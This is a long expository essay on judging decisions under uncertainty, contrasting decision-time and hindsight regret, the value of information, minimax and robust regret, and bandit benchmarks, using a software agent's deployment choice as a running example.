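# Judging AI decisions by what was known at the time or by what became known later

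## Good decisions, bad outcomes and the meaning of regret

Most decisions are made under uncertainty, because their results depend partly on things the chooser does not yet know. Anyone who assesses such a decision afterwards can compare it with the best choice given the information available at the time, or with the best choice given what came to light later as well. The same decision can look sound by one standard and mistaken by the other. Statisticians and decision analysts have studied this difference since the mid-twentieth century, and the people who test and train AI systems now face it too.

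### The vocabulary, with an example

Suppose a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, has finished a change to a company's website. It can deploy the change fast, to every user at once, or slowly, to a few users first while it watches for errors. The fast option gains 10 if the change works (probability 0.999) and loses 1,000 if the change takes the site down (probability 0.001). The slow option gains 5 for certain.

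The two probabilities make up the agent's *model*, a probability distribution over what may happen. The figures 10, 5 and −1,000 are *utilities*, which measure how good or bad each result is for whoever the agent works for. They need not be sums of money. The −1,000 already includes everything that makes an outage bad, so no further penalty for risk is needed.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For the fast route this is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, and for the slow route it is 5, so the fast route is the better option. No single deployment yields 8.99, however, because each one yields either 10 or, very occasionally, a disaster. The ranking also depends on the small probability of an outage. If that probability were about one in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the two routes would have the same expected value, and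 if it were any higher, the slow route would be better.

Agents rarely make just one choice. In a *sequential decision*, each step changes what the agent can do next and often what it knows. For example, an agent might deploy a change, read the error logs, and then either carry on or roll the change back. A *policy* is a rule that gives a choice for every situation that might arise along the way. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) illustrated this with poker in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Before the game starts, a player could in principle write down in a notebook what to do in each position the cards might produce. The notebook is a policy, and a player who chooses one has in effect made every later decision in advance.

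### Regret as a measured shortfall

In decision theory, regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen, whereas in ordinary speech it is a feeling. The usual starting point is *minimax regret*, a rule that Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In his later book he called the quantity "loss" and defined it as the difference between what people could get if they acted with certain knowledge of the facts and what they get from the act they choose. He knew that others preferred "regret", but he found the word "charged with emotion" and worried that readers would assume the chooser always finds out about the shortfall. The word stuck, but his warning still applies, since the shortfall exists whether or not anybody minds or discovers it, and often the chooser never learns of it.

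Under the minimax rule, a person chooses the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. Savage used the example of a ladder that may be defective to explain why the rule should measure regret, the shortfall from the best result available, instead of plain results. Throwing the ladder away and buying another costs 1 whether or not it is sound. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10, through injuries, if it is defective. Someone who only wants to make the worst result as mild as possible will throw the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because any plan that sometimes uses it leaves some chance of a fall. Savage thought this absurd. If the rule uses regret, discarding a sound ladder counts as a mistake of size 2 and using a defective one as a mistake of size 9. A reliable enough test can reduce the worst mistake, so testing can affect the choice.

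Savage wrote that nobody but himself seemed to doubt that the invention was his, but he thought the statistician Abraham Wald had more than foreshadowed it. By the preface to the 1972 edition, he had also turned against the minimax rule and listed it among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day. The rule is flawed because it ignores probabilities. In the deployment example, the largest possible shortfall is 1,005 for the fast route and 5 for the slow one, so an agent following the rule would choose the slow route (or almost always choose it, if allowed to randomise), even if outages happened only once in a million deployments.

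The measure stayed in use after the rule fell out of favor, partly because the subtraction works just as well with probabilities. Savage himself used it this way for groups, such as juries, whose members want the same thing but disagree about the facts. For each member, he took the expected value of the act that member thought most promising and subtracted the expected value of the act the group adopted, using that member's probabilities for both. He admitted that using one formula for both purposes was "only a pun, though a fruitful one". The rest of the subject depends on reusing the formula with values from different models. The result is *decision-time regret* if the values come from the model held when the choice was made, and *hindsight regret* if they come from a model that later evidence has updated.

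### The decision analysts' principle

Decision analysis, the applied discipline that grew out of this theory, judges decisions by the information available at the time. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the name to 1963. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Abbas, Horvitz, Spetzler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined it, was teaching a seminar for General Electric executives when one asked whether the material could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and spent the night wondering how. He held that a probability describes a person's state of knowledge, and he adopted a notation that attached that state of information to every probability. On this view, both a probability and a verdict on a decision are incomplete unless they specify whose knowledge they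 are based on.

The quality of a decision is therefore fixed when someone makes it, whatever happens afterwards. *Defining Decision Quality*, from the Decision Education Foundation, which Howard helped to found, gives the example of someone who applies for a job they really want and does not get it. The rejection does not show that applying was wrong, and it would be sensible to apply again if a similar job came up. In the same way, the agent that deploys fast and takes the site down has made the better choice, despite the worse result. An agent that deploys fast when the chance of an outage is 2 percent has made a bad choice, with an expected value of −10.2, even though there will be no outage 98 times out of 100.

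There are also practical reasons for the principle. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out that managers commonly judge by results, although results may take a long time to appear and managers want a verdict now. Worse, they see only the results of the option they chose, not what the rejected option would have produced, so a good result alone cannot show that the choice was the best one available.

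How far to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome is less settled. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reports that some business writers call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality", and compares good decision-makers to poker players who back the hand with a 51 percent chance and accept that they will often lose. "Irrelevant" is too strong when judging more than one decision. The Decision Education Foundation itself says that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, and if that is true, a long record of outcomes must be evidence about the decisions behind it. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) is more careful, treating an outcome as evidence about a decision but not as the measure of its quality. Its example is an insurer's system that sends claims either to ordinary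 handling or to a specialist. A claim that looked routine may deteriorate for reasons that no reasonable procedure could have anticipated, and a claim that the system mishandled may settle without trouble.

### Three models by which to judge a choice

"The information at the time" is still ambiguous. It can mean what the agent believed or what it should have believed given its evidence. A judge can compute the value of each option from either of these, or from what people know now.

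A variation on the deployment example shows how they differ. Suppose the agent believes the chance of an outage is one in 1,000, but the logs it could have read show that one in 100 changes of this kind fails. It deploys fast, and the change works.

| Model used by the judge | Chance of an outage | Value of fast | Value of slow | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own beliefs | 0.001 | 8.99 | 5 | Fast |
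| What the available evidence supported | 0.01 | −0.1 | 5 | Slow |
| What is known now | 0 | 10 | 5 | Fast |

By its own beliefs the agent chose correctly. By the evidence it chose badly, and present knowledge turns the choice back into the right one. (Present knowledge need not be knowledge of what happened. It may be only a better estimate of the odds, from an audit, say.)

Judging decisions by the agent's own beliefs is a test of consistency. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) presents such a test for language models. Under its standard, subjective expected utility, an agent assigns its own probabilities to what may happen and its own utilities to the consequences, then takes the option with the highest expected utility. A single parameter measures how closely the agent's choices follow that standard, from zero for random choice up towards perfect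 maximisation. The test needs no answer key, which helps when experts disagree about the answers or cost too much to consult. But an agent with absurd beliefs could score perfectly. The beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. In Helzner's simulations, choices under uncertainty gave a good estimate of the sensitivity parameter but left the agent's probabilities and utilities almost as uncertain as before.

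A judge also cannot assume that sincere beliefs match the evidence. In a 1976 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, E. C. Capen of the oil company ARCO described asking more than 1,200 people at meetings of petroleum engineers to give ranges for the answers to ten factual questions, such as the span of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some groups had to give ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the answer, and others ranges they were only 30 percent sure of. The true answers should have fallen outside the ranges 2 percent of the time for the first groups and 70 percent for the second. They fell outside about 68 percent of the time, whatever level of confidence Capen asked for. An engineer could therefore reason impeccably from a "98 percent" range and still be relying on a bad model.

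*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), a proposed framework for testing AI advisers, judges decisions by the evidence available when they were made. It gives the system information in scripted stages and scores each decision against what has been released so far. Its rule is that "hidden facts and later outcomes cannot make a justified earlier decision inadequate". Deciding which evidence counts as available is hard, because an agent could always claim not to know what was in a log it never opened. The framework therefore fixes in advance which questions the system may ask and what it must give up to get the answers. If the system issues a consequential instruction without making a required inquiry, the failure stays on its record even if the missing information turns up later.

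*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), a study of bargaining between people and AI systems, makes a similar distinction. It calls regret forced when a player accepts an offer and a better one appears a turn later, and unforced when the better option was already available. Only unforced regret is a criticism of the decision as the player faced it. The study's "no regret" category is less clear because it covers choices that were optimal given both the available information and later events, which are two different tests.

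Judging a decision by what is known now sets a standard that no real decision-maker could have met, but the standard can still be useful. Howard compared the clairvoyant, an imaginary adviser who knows the facts in advance, to the Carnot engine in thermodynamics, which nobody can build but which engineers use as a benchmark for real engines. The danger is in blaming decision-makers for falling short of the standard. For this reason, Helzner objects to answer keys that consist of actual outcomes, since they may mark down a well-structured decision on the basis of information the agent did not have.

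*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an AI agent must propose a plan from a request and a set of records, some of them out of date. The agent can question a human operator to find out what has changed. The benchmark separates three models of the problem: the one the agent builds, the one it would have if it had learned a given set of hidden facts and no others, and the true one, which includes every hidden fact. It uses Savage's minimax regret to measure how much each fact matters, which depends on what else the agent already knows. If the same plan is best with or without a fact, the regret is zero, and asking about that fact cannot improve the decision.

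### Why AI agents make the question pressing

The problem predates AI systems. Helzner notes that when people make the decisions, much of the standard stays implicit. A senior claims adjuster may never write down a rule, but training and professional norms limit how far their judgement can stray. An employer can't assume that a system making recommendations at scale has this background, so somebody has to state the standard explicitly.

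An AI agent's decisions are also harder to judge by their outcomes because the agent acts in many steps. A coding agent may read files, edit them, run tests and deploy over hundreds of steps, and a failure at the end does not reveal which step was at fault, or whether any was. Error rates, test results and sales figures are logged automatically, but recording what the agent had reason to believe at a given step takes deliberate effort. As with managers' decisions, there is also no record of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

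In reinforcement learning, which Abbas and colleagues trace in part to Howard's early work on policies, developers train a system by rewarding some results and penalising others. This makes the choices behind the rewarded results more likely in future. Suppose the reward depends only on what happened after each deployment. An agent that rightly deploys fast when the chance of a penalty is one in 1,000 will occasionally be penalised 1,000 for the better choice. An agent that deploys fast when the chance is one in 100 will collect its reward of 10 in 99 cases out of 100, even though the choice has a negative expected value. Averages would reveal the difference over enough runs, but probably not over a few dozen, and in the meantime the training strengthens the habit of deploying fast at the worse odds.

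## How the two regrets are computed and how they are related

Decision-time regret and hindsight regret can both be written as short formulas. Let U(a) be the utility that option a yields, and E₀[U(a)] its expected value under the model the agent holds when it chooses. Decision-time regret is then:

R₀(a) = max_b E₀[U(b)] − E₀[U(a)]

Because b ranges over all the options, including a itself, the regret is never negative. In the deployment example, the regret is 0 for the fast route and 8.99 − 5 = 3.99 for the slow one.

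Later some evidence e arrives. Updating the model on e produces new expected values, E[U(a) | e], and hindsight regret uses those instead:

R₁(a; e) = max_b E[U(b) | e] − E[U(a) | e]

The result depends on what kind of evidence e is. If e reveals exactly what happened and what each option would have yielded, hindsight regret is *realised-outcome regret*. This regret is 0 for fast and 5 for slow if the change was sound, and 1,005 for fast and 0 for slow if the change was one that takes the site down.

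Later evidence may also fail to reveal the outcome. Suppose that nine in ten changes touch nothing critical and cannot cause an outage, while the tenth touches the customer database and causes one 1 percent of the time. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds apart faces the same one-in-1,000 chance of an outage as before. An audit then establishes which kind of change this was, but not whether it would have worked. The judge revises the probabilities and recalculates the expected value of each route, which gives *updated-model regret*. For a harmless change, this regret is 0 for the fast route and 5 for the slow one. For a database change, the fast route has an expected value of −0.1, so the regret is 5.1 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one. An agent that deployed a database change fast without causing an outage therefore has an updated-model regret of 5.1 and a realised-outcome regret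 of 0.

### Why the averages agree

In any one case, hindsight regret can be far from decision-time regret. On average, though, the two are tightly linked. Take the expected value of hindsight regret before the evidence arrives, weighting each thing the evidence might show by its probability under the agent's original model:

E₀[R₁(a; e)] = E₀[max_b E[U(b) | e]] − E₀[E[U(a) | e]]

The last term is simpler than it looks. Averaging the revised estimates of an option's value over everything the evidence might show gives back the original estimate, E₀[U(a)]. (For the fast route and the audit, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 8.99.) Adding and subtracting max_b E₀[U(b)] then gives

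E₀[R₁(a; e)] = R₀(a) + { E₀[max_b E[U(b) | e]] − max_b E₀[U(b)] }

The first term in the braces is what an agent could expect if it saw the evidence before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses without seeing the evidence. The difference is the *value of information*. It can't be negative, because an agent that sees the evidence can ignore it. It does not depend on *a*, so it adds the same amount to the regret of every option.

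| | Fast | Slow | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time regret | 0 | 3.99 | none |
| Expected updated-model regret, after the audit | 0.51 | 4.50 | 0.51 |
| Expected realised-outcome regret | 1.005 | 4.995 | 1.005 |

An agent that knew the outcome in advance would deploy fast 999 times in 1,000 and slowly once, for an average of 9.995, which is 1.005 more than it can get without that knowledge. With only the audit, which doesn't predict outcomes, it would average 9.5, a gain of 0.51, or about half the gain from knowing the outcome.

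Average hindsight regret therefore ranks the options in the same order as decision-time regret, and the difference between the options is 3.99 under both measures. The best available choice still has an average hindsight regret of 1.005, which the agent could reduce only with better information before the choice, not with better judgement.

This does not apply to single cases. Once in 1,000 deployments, the better option has a realised-outcome regret of 1,005 and the worse one has none.

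The averaging must also use the agent's own model. Suppose the agent believes the chance of an outage is 0.001 when the real rate is 0.01. Over many real deployments, realised-outcome regret will average 10.05 for the fast route and 4.95 for the slow one, so the slow route looks better. The identity still holds if the real rate replaces the believed one throughout. The fast route then falls short by 5.1, the slow route doesn't fall short at all, and foreknowledge is worth 4.95. A long record of realised-outcome regret therefore ranks options by the real rates of events. It is a good way to discover that a model is wrong, but it doesn't show that the agent should have known.

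### A best choice that is certain to fall short

A well-known case from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) separates the two regrets completely. A doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will partly cure the patient. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would be disastrous, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. We can value the partial cure at 8, the complete cure at 10 and the disaster at −100.

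Each of the uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. The partial cure has a value of 8, so it is the best choice, with a decision-time regret of 0 against 53 for each of the others. But the doctor knows in advance that one of the other drugs would do better, so the partial cure always has a realised-outcome regret of 2. Each of the others has a realised-outcome regret of either 0 or 110, which averages 55. For all three options, the average realised-outcome regret is 2 higher than the decision-time regret. This gap equals the value of knowing which drug is which, 10 − 8 = 2.

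A good decision can have regret in hindsight every time, as the drug case shows. A judge who counted how often each choice proved to be the best one would give the partial cure a score of zero and each dangerous drug a score of one half. This was easy to miss in the deployment example, where the better choice also usually turned out best. To preserve the ranking, the judge has to use the average size of the regret rather than the share of cases without regret.

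Philosophers use the case to test theories of right action. If the right act is the one that would in fact have the best results, the doctor ought to prescribe the complete cure, and the partial cure is certainly wrong. But no one in the doctor's position can follow that advice. If the right act is the one with the highest expected value, the partial cure is right. Tanyi lists the case first among problems for such theories while discussing a proposal by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who gives weight to an act's probability of having the best consequences. The partial cure would come last on that measure alone, but Peterson combines it with others, including well-being and equality, before reaching a verdict.

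### Where the value of information comes from

Information is worth more when it would often change the choice and when a lot depends on the change. In *Regret Equals Covariance*, Aldridge (2026) tries to make this exact for a large class of optimisation problems. A planner picks a decision z to minimise a cost c × z without knowing c. (In general c and z are lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.) Let μ be the average of c, and let π\*(c) be the best decision if the planner knew c. Since the planner can do no better than act on μ, Aldridge defines regret as the expected cost of π\*(μ) minus the expected cost of π\*(c). This is the expected hindsight regret of the best decision-time choice, so it equals the value of perfect information.

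A little algebra splits this regret into two parts:

Regret = −Cov(c, π\*(c)) − R, where R = μ × (E[π\*(c)] − π\*(μ))

The covariance measures how the informed decision changes with the cost. It is negative when a planner who knows the costs would do less of something as it becomes more expensive. If the costs never changed the decision, the covariance would be zero and there would be no point in knowing them. The remainder R compares the average informed decision with the decision based on the average cost.

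The deployment example fits this form. Let z be 1 for fast and 0 for slow, and let c be the cost of going fast minus the cost of going slowly, which is −5 if the change works and 1,005 if it does not. The covariance is −1.00899 and R is 0.00399, so regret is 1.00899 − 0.00399 = 1.005, as before.

*Regret Equals Covariance* is named for the case in which R is zero. R is zero whenever the best decision is an affine function of the cost, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of it. The decomposition is sound for linear costs, but the paper makes two mistakes in applying it. One is in an example where c is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 1, and z can be anything from 0 to 1. On average c is −0.5, so an uninformed planner sets z to 1 and expects a cost of −1/2. An informed planner sets z to 1 only when c is negative, and expects a cost of −2/3. The regret is the difference, 1/6, but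 the paper prints 1/2 because it gives R the wrong sign in the final subtraction.

The other mistake concerns problems whose cost has a curved term, such as c × z + z²/2. The best decision is then z = −c, which is affine and gives a cost of −c²/2. The regret is half the variance of c, but the covariance is minus the variance. The paper's formula omits the curved term from the cost, so it gives twice the true regret.

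Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, corrects both. The new derivation imagines turning the uncertainty up gradually, from s = 0, where the cost is always μ, to s = 1, where it varies as much as it really does. At each level the cost is c_s = μ + s(c − μ), and regret accumulates along the way:

Regret = −∫₀¹ (1/s) Cov(c_s, π\*(c_s)) ds

The plain covariance can therefore overstate regret but never understate it. The earlier paper's simulation of a linear problem is consistent with this, with a covariance of about 701 in magnitude and a measured regret of about 606. Where the best decision is affine in the cost, regret is exactly half the covariance. For purely linear costs, an affine rule is constant, so both are zero.

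The decision-stability margin, Aldridge's term for the level of uncertainty at which the best decision first starts to change, also shows how fragile a choice is. In the deployment example, the average relative cost of going fast is −3.99, and in an outage it is 1,008.99 higher. The margin is about 0.4 percent, so even if all departures from the average shrank to that fraction of their real size, the slow route would still be the better choice in an outage. Because the margin is so small, the covariance (1.009) and the regret (1.005) are almost equal.

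*Regret Equals Covariance* claimed that its result greatly reduces computation, but Aldridge's later paper concedes that estimating the covariance generally means finding the best decision in every scenario, which is as much work as computing the regret directly. The result is mainly useful for explaining why information matters in one problem and not in another.

### When the choice determines the evidence

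So far we have assumed that the judge receives the same evidence whichever option the agent takes. In practice, the choice often affects what evidence the judge receives, because people learn about the things they try. When it does, the ranking result can fail.

Suppose a coding agent can use an old tool, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, or a new one, which is equally likely to have a success rate of 90 percent or 40 percent. Each success is worth 1. The new tool has an expected value of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the old one, so the new tool is the better choice, and choosing the old tool has a decision-time regret of 0.05.

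Now suppose that using the new tool reveals its true success rate. If the rate is 90 percent, the agent has no hindsight regret for using the new tool. If it is 40 percent, the old tool would have been better by 0.20. The expected hindsight regret of using the new tool is therefore 0.10. An agent that uses the old tool learns nothing new, so its hindsight regret stays at 0.05, which is lower even though the old tool is the worse choice.

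The derivation above still works for each option separately, but the evidence now depends on the option:

E₀[R₁(a; e_a)] = R₀(a) + value of e_a

This is 0 + 0.10 for the new tool and 0.05 + 0 for the old one. The new tool scores worse only because trying it is informative, so its score would improve if nobody looked at the results.

The result also depends on how much the agent learns. One run of the new tool shows whether it succeeded that time, not its success rate. A success makes the new tool look even better, so it adds no regret. A failure lowers the tool's estimated success rate to about 47 percent and produces a regret of about 0.13. Since failures happen 35 percent of the time, the expected updated-model regret is 0.045. This is slightly below the old tool's 0.05, so the ranking is still correct after one run. It reverses only as further runs make the estimate of the success rate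 more precise.

Judging both options on the same evidence fixes this. If somebody tests the new tool separately, whichever tool the agent used, the expected hindsight regret of using the old tool rises to 0.15, and the new tool again has the lower expected regret, by the original 0.05. Without such a test, a developer who selects agents for low hindsight regret will favour those that avoid trying untested options. This would be a serious mistake if the agent had more tasks to do, because knowing the new tool's success rate is worth an extra 0.10 on every later task.

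### People who expect to feel regret

Economists and psychologists have also studied this dependence, treating regret as a feeling that people foresee and try to avoid. People can only feel regret about what they find out. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) describes Anne, who is choosing between a safe dish and a less reliable one at an Italian restaurant. If she never learns how the other dish would have tasted, she has nothing to regret. But another diner, Barry, can make her regret her choice if his own choice reveals what she missed.

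Such feelings do not always affect behaviour. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) reviews and extends the standard result that people choose as if they felt no regret when regret lowers the value of an option by a fixed multiple of the shortfall. This follows from the identity. Someone who subtracts k times the expected hindsight regret from the value of each option is subtracting k times the decision-time regret, which already ranks the options correctly, plus an amount that is the same for all of them. But that amount is the same only if the evidence is the same. The paper shows that the result does not carry over to its more general setting, even when only one person is choosing. The two tools are an example of how it can fail. The new tool is worth 0.65 − 0.10k and the old one 0.60 − 0.05k, so anyone who gives regret a weight k greater than 1 will prefer the old tool.

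When several people are involved, what one person expects to find out can change what everyone does. Battigalli and colleagues describe Bob, who has a job offer that is about to expire and asks the agency that made it for more time. A better job probably exists elsewhere, but if the agency refuses, he must accept or reject the offer without knowing. If Bob cares enough about avoiding regret, his choice then depends on whether he would later learn if the better job existed, even with the same jobs, salaries and odds. If he would learn, he would reject the offer, and the agency, foreseeing this, gives him the extra time. If he would never learn, he would accept, so the agency refuses.

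Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, applies the idea to Savage's minimax regret rule, which uses no probabilities. For each act Bonanno specifies which states of the world the chooser will be able to tell apart afterwards. In his main example the chooser learns only how much money the act brought in:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret if the chooser learns the state | Largest regret if the chooser learns only the payoff |
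|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | $10 | $10 | $2 | 20 | 5 |
| a2 | $1 | $30 | $1 | 9 | 9 |
| a3 | $4 | $18 | $7 | 12 | 12 |

The rule selects a2 if the chooser will later learn the state, and a1 if the chooser will see only the payoff. Someone who picks a1 and receives $10 cannot tell whether the state was 1, in which case a1 was the best act, or 2, in which case a2 would have paid $20 more. Bonanno counts regret only when people know that they could have done better, that is, when some other act does at least as well in every state still possible and better in at least one. By that standard, this person's regret is zero.

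Bonanno's definition is stricter than the definition of hindsight regret above, which needs only a difference in expected value. If states 1 and 2 were equally likely, a2 would have an expected payoff of $15.50, so the person who received $10 from a1 would have a hindsight regret of $5.50. Bonanno's definition may describe the feeling of regret better, but it's a poor basis for judging decisions, because a chooser can lower their regret score by picking acts whose results are hard to interpret.

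Experiments suggest that people do something like this. Bonanno reviews a 1995 study by Larrick and Boles in which job recruits negotiated over a signing bonus. Some would learn the value of their best alternative only if the negotiation failed, and they were more likely to accept a low offer than recruits who would learn it either way. In experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues, people chose between a safe and a risky gamble and always saw the result of the one they chose. Those who would see the safe gamble's result whatever they chose tended to choose the safe gamble, and those who would see the risky gamble's result whatever they chose tended to choose the risky one. So the wish to avoid regret can make people either more cautious or less cautious.

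Krähmer and Stone (2013), in *Anticipated regret as an explanation of uncertainty aversion*, use the same mechanism to explain why people dislike options with unknown odds. Choosing such an option reveals something about the odds, which changes the chooser's view of what would have been best, much as trying the new tool does. But the evidence for regret theory more broadly is mixed. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, found in an experiment that most people were averse to regret, but did not find the risk attitudes that the theory predicts.

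### "Ex ante" and "ex post" in robust optimisation

These measures are called *ex ante* and *ex post* regret in the optimisation literature. Ex post regret is realised-outcome regret. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) defines it as the cost of a decision, given how the uncertain quantities turned out, minus the lowest cost achievable by someone who knew those quantities from the start.

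Ex ante regret is a form of updated-model regret in which the later evidence reveals the true odds but not the outcome. It compares the expected cost of a decision with the lowest expected cost, and computes both from what Bitar describes as "perfect knowledge of the underlying probability distribution". The decision-maker may not have that knowledge, so ex ante regret is not the same as decision-time regret, although its name suggests it is. Robust optimisation exists because people often know only that the true distribution belongs to some set of candidates.

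The difference is easiest to see with an agent that believes the chance of an outage is 0.001 when it is really 0.01:

| Measure | Benchmark | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time regret | Best option by the agent's own model | 0 | 3.99 |
| Ex ante regret | Best option given the true odds | 5.1 | 0 |
| Ex post regret, averaged over the true odds | Best option given each outcome | 10.05 | 4.95 |

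Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, apply the ex ante measure to medicine. A doctor chooses between, say, monitoring a patient and treating the disease aggressively, and aggressive treatment is better if the probability of illness exceeds some threshold. The doctor estimates that probability from data and acts as if the estimate were correct. Dominitz and Manski measure regret against the choice that someone who knew the true probability would make. If the estimate is misleading, a doctor who follows it consistently can have considerable regret by this measure, even though the decision-time regret, which is computed from the estimate, is zero. The ex ante regret reflects the quality of the prediction model and the threshold, which Dominitz and Manski want to evaluate.

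Since the true distribution is unknown, researchers in robust optimisation usually look for the decision with the smallest worst-case regret over the candidate distributions. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) explain why they use regret instead of cost. They imagine a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, with demand that averages about 100. Optimising for the demand seen in a sample gives an order of about 117 papers. Maximising the worst-case expected profit reduces the order to about 112, although unsold papers cost almost nothing and missed sales are expensive. The larger order earns more under most of the demand distributions they plot. Their objection to using cost resembles Savage's complaint about throwing away ladders that are probably sound.

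If the set contains only one distribution, ex ante and ex post regret lead to the same decision. Fiechtner and Blanchet point out that the hindsight benchmark does not depend on the decision, so subtracting it cannot change which decision is best. They also note that the lowest achievable ex post regret may still be above zero. By the same identity as before, this minimum is the value of perfect information.

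The two measures can lead to different decisions when there is more than one candidate distribution. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of an outage is between 0 and 0.008, and must choose one route outright. The fast route's ex ante regret is highest, at 3.08, when the chance is 0.008. The slow route's is highest, at 5, when the chance is 0. An agent that minimises the worst ex ante regret therefore chooses the fast route. Under ex post regret, the worst case is 8.04 for the fast route and still 5 for the slow route, so an agent that minimises the worst ex post regret chooses the slow route. For any one distribution, the two measures differ by the value of perfect information, but that value varies between distributions. It is 4.96 when the chance of an outage is 0.008, and zero when an outage is impossible, because there is nothing left to find out. Using ex post regret therefore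 adds 4.96 to the fast route's worst case and nothing to the slow route's.

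## What the benchmark may know in a sequence of decisions

A sequence of decisions allows many standards between decision-time knowledge and full hindsight, because information arrives along the way. By the third day of a project, an agent knows things it did not know on the first. The judge has to decide whether the benchmark policy must also wait until the third day to learn them.

### The best feasible policy and the clairvoyant

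A *non-anticipative policy* makes each choice using only the information available by that step. *Risk-averse regret minimization in multi-stage stochastic programs* (Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou, 2021) defines this in terms of scenarios, which are complete accounts of how chance events might turn out. If two scenarios look the same up to some step, a non-anticipative policy makes the same choice at that step in both. The poker player in Savage's example can write a different notebook entry for every position they could recognise at the table, but must use the same entry for positions that differ only in the order of the undealt cards.

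Let V(π, ω) be the value that policy π obtains in scenario ω. The best non-anticipative policy is worth

V\* = max_π E[V(π, ω)]

where π ranges over the non-anticipative policies. The *clairvoyant benchmark* is the value reached by a planner who knows in advance how chance will fall:

V_C = E[max_a V(a, ω)]

Here *a* is a sequence of actions, and the clairvoyant planner can pick a different sequence for each scenario. V_C is never lower than V\*, because the planner could copy the actions of the best non-anticipative policy in every scenario. The gap between them is the value of perfect information for the whole sequence.

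This gap can grow large over a long sequence of decisions. At the usual odds, foreknowledge is worth 1.005 per deployment, so over 1,000 unrelated deployments even an agent that never makes a mistake has an expected regret of 1,005.

### Two coins

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) use a game in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* to make the same point and to show what learning can and cannot do about it. At each step a player tosses one of two coins and receives 1 for heads and nothing for tails. One, the steady coin, lands heads 99 percent of the time. The other comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each step there is a 99 percent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. The player knows these odds but can't see when a replacement happens.

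Tossing the bag coin reveals which kind it is, but this knowledge is almost useless at the next step, because even after heads, the chance that it lands heads again is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The best non-anticipative policy is therefore to toss the steady coin every time, which averages 0.99 per step.

A planner who could see the current bag coin would toss it whenever it was a winning one, and would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 per step. A planner who also knew how every toss would land would earn no more, because both coins would land tails 0.5 percent of the time. Perfect play therefore accrues 0.005 of regret per step for as long as the game lasts.

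If nobody replaced the bag coin, the player could do better by making one trial toss. That toss would lose 0.49 on average but gain 0.005 on every later toss, so it would take 98 later tosses to make up that loss. After the trial toss, the player would match the clairvoyant, and total regret would stop at 0.495. Regret keeps growing in the original game because what the player learns soon goes out of date, although people often read growing regret as a failure to learn.

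A bad policy has much more regret than 0.005 per step. Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm, draws a plausible value for each coin's odds from its current beliefs and tosses the coin with the higher draw. It tosses the bag coin at least 49.5 percent of the time and earns at most 0.75 per step. Its regret against the clairvoyant is at least 0.245 per step, and all but 0.005 of that is avoidable.

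The unavoidable part can be larger. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) uses a steady coin that lands heads only 80 percent of the time. A planner who sees the bag coin then earns 0.9 per step. When replacement is almost certain, the best feasible policy earns about 0.8, so even a perfect player looks mediocre because it falls short of the benchmark by about 0.1 per step.

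They also found that this regret can depend on how one describes the game. The usual measure in such problems, *dynamic regret*, compares the player with a planner who knows the current odds of each option. Suppose a new bag coin arrives at every step. If we describe it as a coin that is certain to win or certain to lose, the planner knows which and earns 0.9. If we describe it as a fair coin, the planner knows only that the odds are even and earns 0.8. No player could tell the two descriptions apart by playing, yet perfect play has a regret of 0.1 per step under the first and none under the second. Specifying which *results* the planner knows removes the ambiguity, because a planner who knows how both coins will land earns 0.9 under either description.

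A benchmark can also be too easy. *Weak regret* compares the player's earnings with those from always tossing the best single coin. If replacements are rare, a good player tosses the bag coin while it is winning and goes back to the steady coin when the bag coin stops winning. This earns nearly 0.9 per step, against 0.8 for the best single coin, so the player's regret is about −0.1. A player with zero weak regret may therefore be earning nearly 0.1 less per step than it could.

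### Two confusing names

Liu and colleagues, in their work on predictive sampling, define their benchmarks by results rather than odds, but the benchmarks' names are easy to misread. "Hindsight regret" compares the player with a planner who, at each step, knows all *past* results of every option, including those the player did not try. "Foresight regret" uses a planner who knows all *future* results but not the current step's result.

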